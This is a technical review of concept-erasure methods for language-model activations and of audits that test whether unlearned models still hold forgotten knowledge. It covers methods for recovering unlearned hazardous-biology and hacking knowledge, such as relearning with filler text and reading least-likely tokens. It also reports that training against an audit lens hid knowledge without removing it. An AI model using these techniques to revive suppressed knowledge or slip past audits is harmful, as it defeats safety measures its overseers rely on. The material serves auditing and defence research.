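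A linear probe trained and scored on the data used to compute the LEACE eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the formula guarantees. On new faces, where the guarantee is only approximate, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903, so LEACE gave almost no protection against them. It did little damage to the useful attribute, with linear classifiers losing less than 0.02 of AUC on average.

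### Kernels and density matching

A kernel method replaces the activations with a much longer list of functions of them, which can include products and curves. Several researchers tried to strengthen linear erasure by applying it to this list. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the list's entries. An attacker who combines the entries nonlinearly may still recover the attribute, just as multiplying two activations defeats ordinary linear erasure.

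Density matching has a more ambitious target, which is to make the whole distribution of activations the same in each group. LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for a set of directions to delete so that the groups become indistinguishable in the remaining ones. It measures the difference between two groups by

D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

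Here a and a′ are activations from one group, b and b′ are from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. If the two groups have the same distribution, vectors are as similar across groups as within them, so D is zero. For the Gaussian similarity score that LEOPARD uses, D is zero only if the distributions are identical.

In the earlier four-point example, which LEACE leaves unchanged, deleting either activation would make the two groups identical, but it would also delete everything else that activation carried. LEOPARD's user chooses how many directions to keep, and therefore how much content to lose. The method assumes that only some directions carry the attribute. If every direction carries a trace of it, removing it completely requires deleting them all.

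Akbari and colleagues measured how much of the protected attribute remained after applying five earlier methods. These included a kernel method and two that spread out the vectors within each group, but not LEOPARD. The tests used biographies labelled with gender and profession and two collections of tweets labelled with race. Even with the best of the five methods, attackers predicted the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than they would by always guessing the more common group.

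### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a neural network to rewrite the activations. Its loss includes a measure called HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activations and functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the activations and the attribute are independent. Training lowers HSIC between the new activations and the attribute, and raises it between the new activations and the content to be kept.

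These aims conflict, so Obliviator works in rounds. After each round, it selects functions of the rewritten activations that covary strongly with the useful content but not with the attribute, and passes their values to the next round. A single-round version failed to remove gender from the biographies.

To test each result, the researchers trained three small neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs), which use a kernel to draw curved boundaries, as attackers and reported the accuracy of the best one. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to the more common group's share on all three datasets. Using different kinds of attackers mattered because, in one trial with a deep network and no rounds, the neural attackers were at chance while an SVM reached about 80%. The neural attackers did as well as the SVM after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information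 had been present all along and the neural attackers had failed to learn to detect it.

Erasing a protected attribute reduces accuracy on the useful task much more when the attribute is closely correlated with that task. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of each racial group among happy and sad tweets, then erased information about race until attackers could predict it with 55% accuracy. When the shares were equal, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

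### Giving the attribute to the decoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) describes a simpler method. An encoder compresses the activations into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from the code and the person's true attribute. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the attribute. Because the decoder already has the attribute, the code doesn't have to contain it, which leaves its capacity free for everything else.

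A short calculation shows why reconstruction is the right target. Write A for the original activations, R for the code and Z for the attribute. If R is computed from A and is independent of Z, then

I(A; R) = H(A | Z) − H(A | R, Z)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the code keeps the most information when the second term is zero. This happens when the decoder can reconstruct A exactly.

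Simai and colleagues call a code *perfectly nonlinearly guarded* if it is independent of the attribute and keeps as much other content as possible. They prove that any code with perfect reconstruction and independence meets this definition. The theorem concerns how much useful content survives. It assumes independence, so it gives an auditor no evidence that a particular code has lost the attribute. It also assumes that all the other content is independent of the attribute, which is unrealistic for professions and gender. In a simulation that broke this second assumption, attackers stayed at chance, and the code lost mainly the content that was entangled with the attribute.

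On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the method kept much more information about profession than Obliviator did at the same level of erasure:

| Version of the activations | Best attacker on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | at least 99.4% | 80.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
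| Conditional encoder-decoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.7% | about 30% |

All the figures come from Simai and colleagues, who trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. A typical run may leak more about the protected attribute or keep less of the other information. Erasure was also less complete on some other models. Attackers using vectors from a small Llama model still identified gender 63% of the time.

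The choice of attacker again affected the result. On one collection of tweets, where always guessing the more common group would be right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network identified race with 52.9% accuracy and an SVM with 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar vectors, did best at 57.3%.

Simai and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which needs no attacker. It computes HSIC between the codes and the real labels, recomputes it for 500 shuffles of the labels, and rejects independence if the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. They tested 20 samples of each size from that collection. The test rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000, and 13 of the samples of 5,000. Chance alone would produce about one rejection at each size. The codes still depended on race, but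 so weakly that an auditor with 1,000 tweets would have missed it.

### When the recipient knows something else

In all these tests, the attacker has only the released activations. Recipients usually know more, such as a patient's diagnosis or the job an applicant wants. That extra knowledge can let them infer the protected attribute from activations that appear harmless on their own.

In the smallest case, the attribute Z and another fact W are independent fair coin flips. The released bit R equals Z when W is 0 and the opposite of Z when W is 1.

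| W, known to the recipient | Z, the attribute | R, the released bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only R = 1 learns nothing about Z, because the two rows with R = 1 have opposite values of Z. Someone who also knows that W = 0 learns that Z = 1. I(Z; R) is therefore zero, but R gives one bit of information about Z once W is known. No probe on R alone, however powerful, could detect this information, and a perfect eraser would have nothing to remove.

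He and colleagues call such information *conditional leakage*. They distinguish it from *imputation*, where the recipient guesses the attribute from W alone. They proved that conditional leakage is unavoidable when W is the useful task and is associated with the attribute. In that case, a release that is independent of the attribute but carries information about W must reveal something about the attribute to people who know W.

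A release that reveals nothing about sex on its own can still reveal it to someone who knows a person's profession. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while the shares are reversed for men. The release is a one-bit guess at each person's profession. To be independent of sex, the guess must be "nurse" equally often for women and men, say half the time. The most accurate way to do this is to label 30 of every 80 female nurses "surgeon" and 30 of every 80 male surgeons "nurse", and label everyone else correctly. The guess is then right 70% of the time and is independent of sex. But a recipient who knows that someone is a nurse and sees the label "surgeon" can be certain that the person is a woman.

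The researchers ran a realistic test on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886.

LEACE passed both of the usual audits. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. On patients the eraser had not seen, the best attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so the activations seemed to reveal no more about treatment than the diagnosis did. He and colleagues then gave the attacker the diagnosis and scored it only on comparisons between images with the same diagnosis, where knowing the diagnosis doesn't help. The AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.870 before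 erasure, so most of the information about treatment beyond the diagnosis had survived.

On new celebrity photographs, the same kind of test gave 0.860 to 0.900, and LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage. But neural attackers did almost as well without knowing the other attribute, so much of the leakage in both datasets is nonlinear information that LEACE is not designed to remove. The X-rays show conditional leakage more clearly. When the researchers computed the eraser on the released activations themselves, so that its guarantee held exactly, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 in one diagnostic group and 0.530 in the other.

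The proposed remedy, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnostic group instead of overall. With it, the two linear scores fell to 0.502 and 0.483. It also did less damage than LEACE to a linear classifier for collapsed lungs, whose AUC was 0.907 on the original activations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Neural attackers given the diagnosis did about equally well against both erasers (0.771 and 0.767). Attackers without the diagnosis reached 0.857 against TC-LEACE, so an auditor who ignored the diagnosis would have preferred LEACE.

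The X-ray evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and only 34 images in each test set show the rarest combination, a tube but no collapsed lung. The study also tested only linear erasers. Nobody has yet reported how much Obliviator or the conditional encoder-decoder leaks to recipients who know the task label, but the proof applies to them too. If either method made the activations of the biographies fully independent of gender while keeping profession readable, it would have to leak gender to someone who knew the profession.

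### A certificate against every classifier

Better attackers can only raise the estimate of what leaks. A guarantee needs an upper limit that holds for every classifier, including those nobody has tried. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, set out five requirements for such a certificate. It must:

- hold with high probability for the particular dataset that the organisation has;
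- hold for a finite sample, not only in the limit of unlimited data;
- make no assumption about how the data are distributed;
- make no assumption about which classifiers recipients will use;
- give a limit below 100% when someone computes it on real data.

They certify the difference between two groups' approval rates. For any yes-or-no decision based on the released data,

difference in approval rates ≤ 2 × (accuracy of the best possible attacker) − 1

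where the accuracy is the average over the two groups. This is the same relation between accuracy and decisions that holds for linear scores, extended to every classifier. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the best possible attacker for vectors of thousands of continuous numbers, and a trained attacker may fall short of it.

FARE solves this by restricting what the encoder can output. A decision tree sorts people into a small number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same released vector, so a recipient learns only which cell a person is in. The best attacker guesses whichever group is over-represented in that cell, and its accuracy can be calculated by counting the members of each group in each cell. For example, if the first of two cells holds 60% of the women and 40% of the men, the best attacker is right 60% of the time. Approval rates based on the released vectors can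 then differ by at most 20 points between women and men, which happens when everyone in the first cell is approved and no one in the second is.

In real data the shares are estimates, so the procedure adds a margin for the overall size of each group, for each group's share of each cell, and for the average over cells. These margins limit how many cells are practical. Suppose 10,000 people are spread evenly over 10 cells, with equal numbers from each group in every cell. The sample shows no difference between the groups, but the margin for the cell shares alone gives a certificate of about 9 points at 95% confidence. With 100 cells, the certificate is about 35 points.

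In a test on health records, with age as the protected attribute, one classifier trained on FARE's output was 79.3% accurate, and its decisions differed by 26.2 points between age groups. The certified upper limit on that difference was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds on the same output, half of them designed to discriminate as much as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Some were more unfair than the first classifier, so testing with one type of model would have understated the risk.

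Sorting data into cells discards detail. On the tasks for which the researchers had built the cells, this lowered the best accuracy by at most 1.5 points compared with unrestricted data. On other tasks, the loss was often larger. In one of them, with measured differences in decisions of no more than 20 points, FARE's classifier was 67.4% accurate, while a rival method without a certificate reached 73.0%. FARE's certified limit on those differences was 48 points. The experiments used tables of personal data. The same mathematics would apply to a language model's activations, but sorting them into a few dozen cells would discard most of what makes them useful.

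The certificate is also valid only if recipients use nothing beyond the released cells. In the coin-flip example, the certificate could approach zero with enough data, even though a recipient who knew W could discriminate perfectly. An organisation that expects recipients to know the task label can compute the certificate separately for each label, but this requires enough people from both groups in every cell.

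### Decisions that do not differ

Many organisations never release activations, so an employer who screens applicants with a language model may only need to show that its decisions do not depend on race or sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares how often models recommended an interview for candidates of different apparent race and gender. Gaps in these rates appeared when the prompts included realistic details about the employer, and telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably remove them. Editing the activations along directions associated with race and gender made the gaps much smaller.

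This kind of edit is linear, so a neural network might still predict an applicant's race from the edited activations. That would be a failure if the employer published the activations, but it does not matter to the applicants as long as the model's recommendations no longer depend on race.

If the activations are independent of race, every decision computed from them alone will approve the groups at equal rates. But equal approval rates don't show whether the activations contain information about race, and they apply only to the model, task and applicants tested. A new prompt or a different job can bring back a gap, as adding realistic details did in the hiring experiments.

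Equal overall rates can also hide unequal treatment of similar people. In one of Obliviator's experiments, a classifier had to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. Erasure reduced the difference in its answers between racial groups from 21.9 points to 0.6. But among tweets with the same correct answer, the gap in how often the classifier gave that answer fell only from 21.1 points to 4.2. An employer therefore has to decide whether the claim concerns all applicants or equally qualified ones, because the two claims need different tests.

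When a single model makes a single kind of decision, the appropriate test is to vary the attribute in realistic applications and bound the difference in outcomes. Erasing the attribute can help reduce that difference, but the organisation doesn't need to prove that it has been erased. Linear guarding, which prevents linear models from recovering the attribute, is enough if every recipient will use only linear models and the organisation checks it on new data and within groups of people who are alike in whatever the recipients know about them.

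For an unrestricted release, the organisation should train several kinds of nonlinear attacker on held-out people, give the attackers the side information that recipients are likely to have, and report the best result as a lower bound on what leaks. If it needs an upper bound, it has to release something as coarse as FARE's cells. If that would make the data useless, it can only protect the attribute by controlling who receives the activations and what they may do with them.

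## Looking for knowledge an unlearned model no longer shows

Unlearning changes a model's weights, usually through further training, whereas erasing an attribute from activations leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can easily show that an unlearned model no longer answers questions about the targeted subject, but it is much harder to show that the weights no longer contain the information needed to answer them.

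### What removal means

Mutual information with the activations cannot detect a stored fact, which is the same for every prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by letting the fact vary instead of the prompt. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948 but could easily have been 1949. Suppose a developer could train and unlearn a model many times, using texts that give the year as 1948 in half the runs and as 1949 in the other half. Unlearning has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the final weights which texts the model had read. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

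I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Because training involves chance, the final weights may still differ from run to run, but the differences must not depend on the answer. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Knowing what the organisation is, for example, is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago.

A model that has merely stopped answering does not meet this condition. If it replies "I don't know" in every run, its answers are the same in both groups of runs, but the weights may still differ according to the year.

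Unlearning can even write the answer back into the weights. Gradient ascent, a common method, trains the model to make the text it is meant to forget less likely. If this pushes the true year to the bottom of the model's ranking of possible years, then 1948 comes last in the half of the runs where it is the true year, and 1949 comes last in the other half. Anyone who knows the method can then find the true year by checking which year ranks last.

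Nobody can run this experiment on a large model, so auditors try to recover the unlearned answers instead. If they recover many that nobody could have guessed, the weights must contain information about them. Failing to recover them is weaker evidence that the information is gone, and how weak depends on the method. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal, since knowledge hard enough to reach may do no harm. But developers have tended to overestimate how hard it is to reach.

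### Asking the model

The weakest test is to ask each question once. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, measured how much remaining knowledge this misses. They wrote 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and made a small Llama model unlearn the answers. They then asked each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after three other questions with answers. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every version. For one unlearning method, this raised the measured share of facts the model still knew by 43 percentage points. The original model's score also rose, by 31 points, so part of the increase comes from making more attempts.

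The scoring can mislead too. Many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two sentences share in the same order. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", it gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 0.5 and "The capital of France is Marseille" a score of 0.83. Singh and colleagues instead had another language model judge the answers, and its judgments closely matched those of six human raters.

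Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single answer may not be typical. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) drew 64 answers to each question in TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then unlearns some of them. One unlearned model gave the forgotten answer 18.6% of the time in the ordinary test but scored 75.9% over 64 attempts, compared with 84.3% for the original model. Some of the increase may be luck, since 64 attempts would also help a model that had never learned the biographies.

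If no paraphrase or sample produces a correct answer, the auditor has learned how the model responds to questions of this kind, but the weights could still contain every answer.

### Looking at the probabilities

An auditor with full access can also examine the probabilities of the answers that the model didn't give. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained a model until it had memorised the birth year, blood type, postcode and insurance number of each of 400 invented people, then used five methods to make it unlearn some of these details.

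After unlearning with a version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. For each position in a postcode, the auditors then took the character that the model rated *least* likely among the letters and digits that could appear there. This recovered nearly 97% of the forgotten postcodes, scored by matching characters, and nothing from a model that had never seen them. The test covered only five people, but luck could not explain so close a match. The unlearning had marked the right answer as the one to avoid, a problem noted in the definition of removal.

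Another of the five methods trains the model to refuse. When the auditors took this model's most likely valid answer, the error on forgotten birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means 20 or more years out. They recovered much less after negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent. But the best match among the NPO model's most likely postcodes was still closer to the truth than the best match among the same number of random postcodes. If this test doesn't recover an answer, then the answer isn't at the top or bottom of the model's ranking, but it may still rank higher than chance.

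### Why probes miss knowledge in the weights

Probes that look for unlearned knowledge in a model's activations can miss it because of how some unlearning methods work. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model so that its activations in certain layers move towards a random vector on harmful prompts and stay nearly the same on other prompts. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on RMU models, although carefully written prompts can still draw out the knowledge. This is probably because the scrambling affects the prompts that RMU trained on, and a different prompt can reach the same knowledge without triggering the scrambling. A failed probe therefore shows only that, on the prompts the auditor used, the activations didn't contain the knowledge in a form the probe could read.

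Three audits from 2026 use more sensitive instruments, and they disagree about which unlearning methods work.

### Decoders trained on each layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues first proved that a model can reveal nothing in its output while its activations hold any amount of information about the forgotten answer. The model's last step computes a score for each token from the final activations, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax. Suppose that moving the activations along some direction raises every token's score by the same amount c. Then

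exp(sᵢ + c) / Σ exp(sⱼ + c) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

and the probabilities don't change. The position along that direction could encode the forgotten answer without affecting the next word. Unlearning can therefore silence the output by making the last step insensitive to a direction, and leave the information in place for anyone who reads the activations in another way.

To test whether unlearned models retain such information, the researchers trained a decoder for each layer, a new output step that produced answers directly from that layer's activations. They trained the decoders on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the other 20%. On TOFU, the decoders recovered more information from the intermediate layers of almost every unlearned model than appeared in its output. In an example from a set of news stories, a model gave the year of a party as 2004, while the decoder on layer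 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

RMU did badly on this test. The decoders recovered substantially more from it than from two rival methods, even though it had the lowest multiple-choice score on questions about hazardous biology (31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5%) and earlier linear probes had found little in its activations. Apart from the softmax, these decoders are also linear, but they write out a whole answer, feeding each token back into the model, whereas the earlier probes only had to choose among a few options.

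The models may have kept less than these numbers suggest. The TOFU test has 400 forgotten questions about 20 authors. Unless the train-test split kept each author's questions together, a decoder could have learned a name or birthplace in training and repeated it in the test. Training the same decoders on a model that had never seen these authors would show whether this happened. The layer-by-layer results include the original model for comparison, but not a model that had never seen these authors.

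### Information shared with the original model

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare an unlearned model's activations with the original's. They take passages from the forgotten data and from elsewhere, and measure how well each model's activations distinguish the two kinds. What only the original's activations reveal counts as unlearned, and what both models reveal counts as residual. Writing Y for whether a passage belongs to the forgotten data and B for the original model's activations,

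I(Y; B) = unlearned + residual

They estimate the residual by training one linear probe on each model's last hidden layer and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is the entropy of Y minus the average surprise of these matched probes. On TOFU, the residual for an 8-billion-weight Llama model was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 bits after RMU, compared with 0.002 bits for a model trained without the forgotten data. Across three model families, the residual's correlation with the success of two methods of recovering the knowledge was between 0.45 and 0.71. For a standard test of whether a text was in the training data, the correlations were between 0.24 and 0.51.

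There are two reasons for caution. The probes detect whether a passage comes from the forgotten data, so a model could score badly because it recognises an author whose biography it no longer retains, or score well while still retaining the biography. The estimates are also inconsistent. The unlearned and residual information should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because each method starts from the same original model. For Llama, the total ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU, a spread almost as large as the difference in residual information between the best and worst methods.

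### The Jacobian lens

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked whether auditing a model's internals can predict how easily the knowledge will return. They used the *Jacobian lens*, which approximates what a model's later layers would do with the activations of an earlier one. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how a small change in each activation at one layer affects each activation at a later layer. Averaging it over ordinary text produces a fixed matrix. The auditor multiplies the earlier layer's activations by this matrix and applies the model's output step, which ranks tokens by how strongly the earlier activations promote them.

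Each audit question points to a forgotten author without naming them. The name counts as accessible if any part of it is among the ten highest-ranked tokens in any of the chosen layers. The audit uses only questions on which the model doesn't say the name. If A is the share of these questions with an accessible name, the score is

(A of unlearned model − A of model that never learned) / (A of original model − A of model that never learned)

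A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and a score of 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model trained without the author.

The researchers audited 398 publicly available unlearned models, which covered eight methods. In 85% of them, names were more accessible than in the model that never learned them, and the median score was 0.69. The results for individual methods are hard to reconcile with those of the information audit, although both used TOFU:

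| Method | Residual information (Goel and colleagues) | Median lens score (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 bits | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.26 bits | 0.00 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.14 bits | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.08 bits | 0.88 |
| Never trained on the forgotten data | 0.002 bits | 0 by definition |

(Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten with ordinary training on the text to keep.) Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, but the training settings also matter. Some RMU models had lens scores near 0.05 and others near 0.6. An auditor should therefore test the exact model the developer intends to release, because results for other models unlearned by the same method are weak evidence about it.

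To test the forecasts, Song and colleagues trained some of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and measured how much they recovered about the other forgotten authors. They gave the same training to the model that never learned about any of these authors and subtracted its gains. Models with higher lens scores recovered faster, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of training steps needed. The correlation between the score and the amount recovered was 0.35 overall, but only 0.18 among models that had passed the ordinary tests of forgetting, the ones for which developers most need a forecast. The audit also couldn't predict which facts would return, since its AUC for individual facts was 0.504 and chance is 0.5.

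The lens also stopped being informative once developers trained against it. When the researchers added a penalty for accessible names to an unlearning method, the lens score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that further training revived rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The penalty had made the names harder for the lens to detect without removing them. A low score is therefore good evidence that the knowledge is gone only if the developer did not use the lens in training.

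Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success when they trained a model against their own decoders, perhaps because they kept retraining the decoders as the model changed. After further training on some of the forgotten news articles, the model scored 26.8 for reproducing the articles' text, while models unlearned with five other methods scored at least 39.5. But on TOFU, it recovered just as much of the forgotten material as a model unlearned with NPO.

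### Lower precision

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory. This can bring back forgotten knowledge, because unlearning may change each weight so little that rounding undoes the change. For example, if the rounded values are 0.1 apart, a weight that was 0.32 before unlearning and 0.29 afterwards rounds to 0.3 in both cases. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding to a few bits restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

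Rounding doesn't always recover much. In the tests on invented people, rounding alone recovered little, and reading the output probabilities recovered far more. Singh and colleagues rounded a model that they had unlearned with their own method, JensUn, to 8 and then 4 bits per weight, and it still answered none of the forgotten questions. This shows that the changes to the weights were large enough to survive rounding. But large changes can also hide knowledge without removing it, so the result is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The test is still useful because it takes little effort, and if rounding does bring the answers back, the model hadn't lost the knowledge.

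### Retraining on independent facts

Further training is the strongest test in regular use. Earlier versions trained the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and counted how quickly it recovered them. But a quick recovery is hard to interpret, because the training also teaches the facts. Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 test to separate recovering knowledge from learning it:

1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
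2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157).

One of Deeb and Roger's datasets contained 20th-century events and their years. They trained the model on 628 events and tested it on the other 157. The years of some events reveal almost nothing about the years of others, so if the model gets the 157 right, the answers must already have been in its weights, and the training only restored its tendency to give them. Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated birthdays. They took a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

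The test covered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three unlearning methods and three datasets of facts the model had learned in its original training. In every case, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both had the same retraining. On the dated events, accuracy after retraining remained high even when the unlearning was so aggressive that the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep.

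The test also passed a positive control. The researchers trained a set of birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birthdays. The first half must still have contained them, but the model's accuracy on them fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

Results differed for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which is additional training after the original run. For the random birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. With four options, guessing alone would give at least 25%, so there may have been little real recovery. The facts in TOFU also come from fine-tuning, so benchmarks like it may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

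Even if retraining fails to recover the facts, they may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact separately, for instance in a different layer, so recovering some would not help recover the rest. The test also does not work for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

### Relearning from unrelated text

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the new training data don't contain it, which researchers call *benign relearning*. The usual explanation was that training on text about the same topic restores the knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar wording matters more than topic.

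Researchers re-examined a benchmark in which training on text about closely related topics had recovered the most unlearned knowledge. Its datasets differed in size, so the model had trained for more steps on the larger ones. When the researchers made the number of steps equal and took the best result at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text ("lorem ipsum") restored about as much knowledge as passages describing Harry Potter. Filler text cannot teach a model about Harry Potter, so the knowledge must have been in the model already.

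In a more controlled experiment, they unlearned ten of the TOFU authors and tested whether the model could give an author's full name from a birthplace and birth date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors with the same wording as the test. The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names far better. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though some of their answers contained the names the model was supposed to produce.

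The explanation is that unlearning had mainly removed the model's ability to begin the answer. An answer such as "The full name of the author is…" consists mostly of stock phrasing, which is nearly the same for every author. The researchers found that unlearning had reduced the probability the model assigned to this phrasing much more than the probability it assigned to the names. Training the model on the same sentence with other names restored the beginning, and the model then produced the forgotten name. An auditor who had retrained the model only on text about the forgotten authors could have concluded that their names were gone.

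They also tried to fix this by paraphrasing the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps with the paraphrased questions, relearning brought back no names. Unlearning now suppressed the names as strongly as the phrasing, and did less damage to the model's other knowledge. But the relearning questions had also become less similar to the text used in unlearning. Their similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as low as for the questions about the same authors that had failed before, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker test. To test both versions fairly, an auditor would have to write relearning data that resemble whatever text the developer used for unlearning.

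### Methods that resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general account of why forgotten facts return together. A model's activations on the forgotten texts vary mostly along a few directions, which many of the texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the activations mainly along these dominant directions. Training on some of the facts then reverses the change for all of them. By their approximation, the share of the change along direction k that T steps of further training will reverse is

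1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ is how widely the activations spread along that direction and c is a constant. Their method, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the others.

They tested it with the split that Deeb and Roger introduced. These are the results for questions about hacking, with a general knowledge test to show the side effects:

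| Model | General knowledge | Hacking questions after unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | not reported |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that changes the outputs of the parts of each layer where many researchers think a model stores facts. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each training update. Recovery was about 28 points with MLP Breaking alone, 17 with CIR added, and 5.7 with minor component unlearning added as well, so CIR and minor component unlearning each account for about half of the reduction. The combination of all three is a large improvement on RMU, with almost no loss of general knowledge.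 Without CIR, however, adding minor component unlearning to RMU lowered the retrained score only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

JensUn, the method from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the facts it is meant to forget. Its loss function produces small updates at first, so it does little damage to the model's other abilities. Before unlearning, the model scored 76% on their 100 historical facts by the strict test with paraphrases. After 400 steps of JensUn, it scored 1%, and further training on unrelated facts raised this only to 3%. Gradient difference also reduced the score to 1%, but the same further training brought it back to 48%.

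The length of unlearning also mattered. Models given 200 and 400 steps of JensUn looked equally successful at first, but after training on questions about related events, the 200-step model went from 0% to 23%, compared with 3% for the 400-step model.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on the forgotten facts about two of their five subjects, and it then correctly answered 9 of the 60 questions about the other three. In a smaller test on the Salem witch trials, they trained it on ten forgotten facts, and it correctly answered one of ten questions about the others. With so few questions, the true rate could be as high as 39% (the one-sided 95% upper bound, if the questions are independent).

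### Why resistance is not removal

A model that resists further training may still hold the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult, with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. With the right settings, the defended model became as accurate as the original model after the same training. An auditor who had tried only one standard setting might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

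The formula from Xiao and colleagues suggests that their own method, which unlearns along minor directions, similarly delays recovery. Along a direction with a tenth of the spread, training needs a hundred times as many steps to reverse the same share of the change, and an attacker with more computing power could train for longer. The researchers argue that the training signal along these directions is too inconsistent to rebuild the knowledge even with longer training. However, they tested only a limited amount of further training and left lower precision and cleverly written prompts to future work. They also warn that developers may place too much trust in unlearning.

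JensUn trains the model to say "No idea" whatever the true answer is, but nothing in the loss rewards it for losing that answer, so the model may still know it. The refusal-trained models in the postcode study responded in much the same way when questioned, yet the birth years they were meant to forget were still their most likely valid answers. An auditor should therefore examine the output probabilities of a refusal-trained model even if it has withstood further training.

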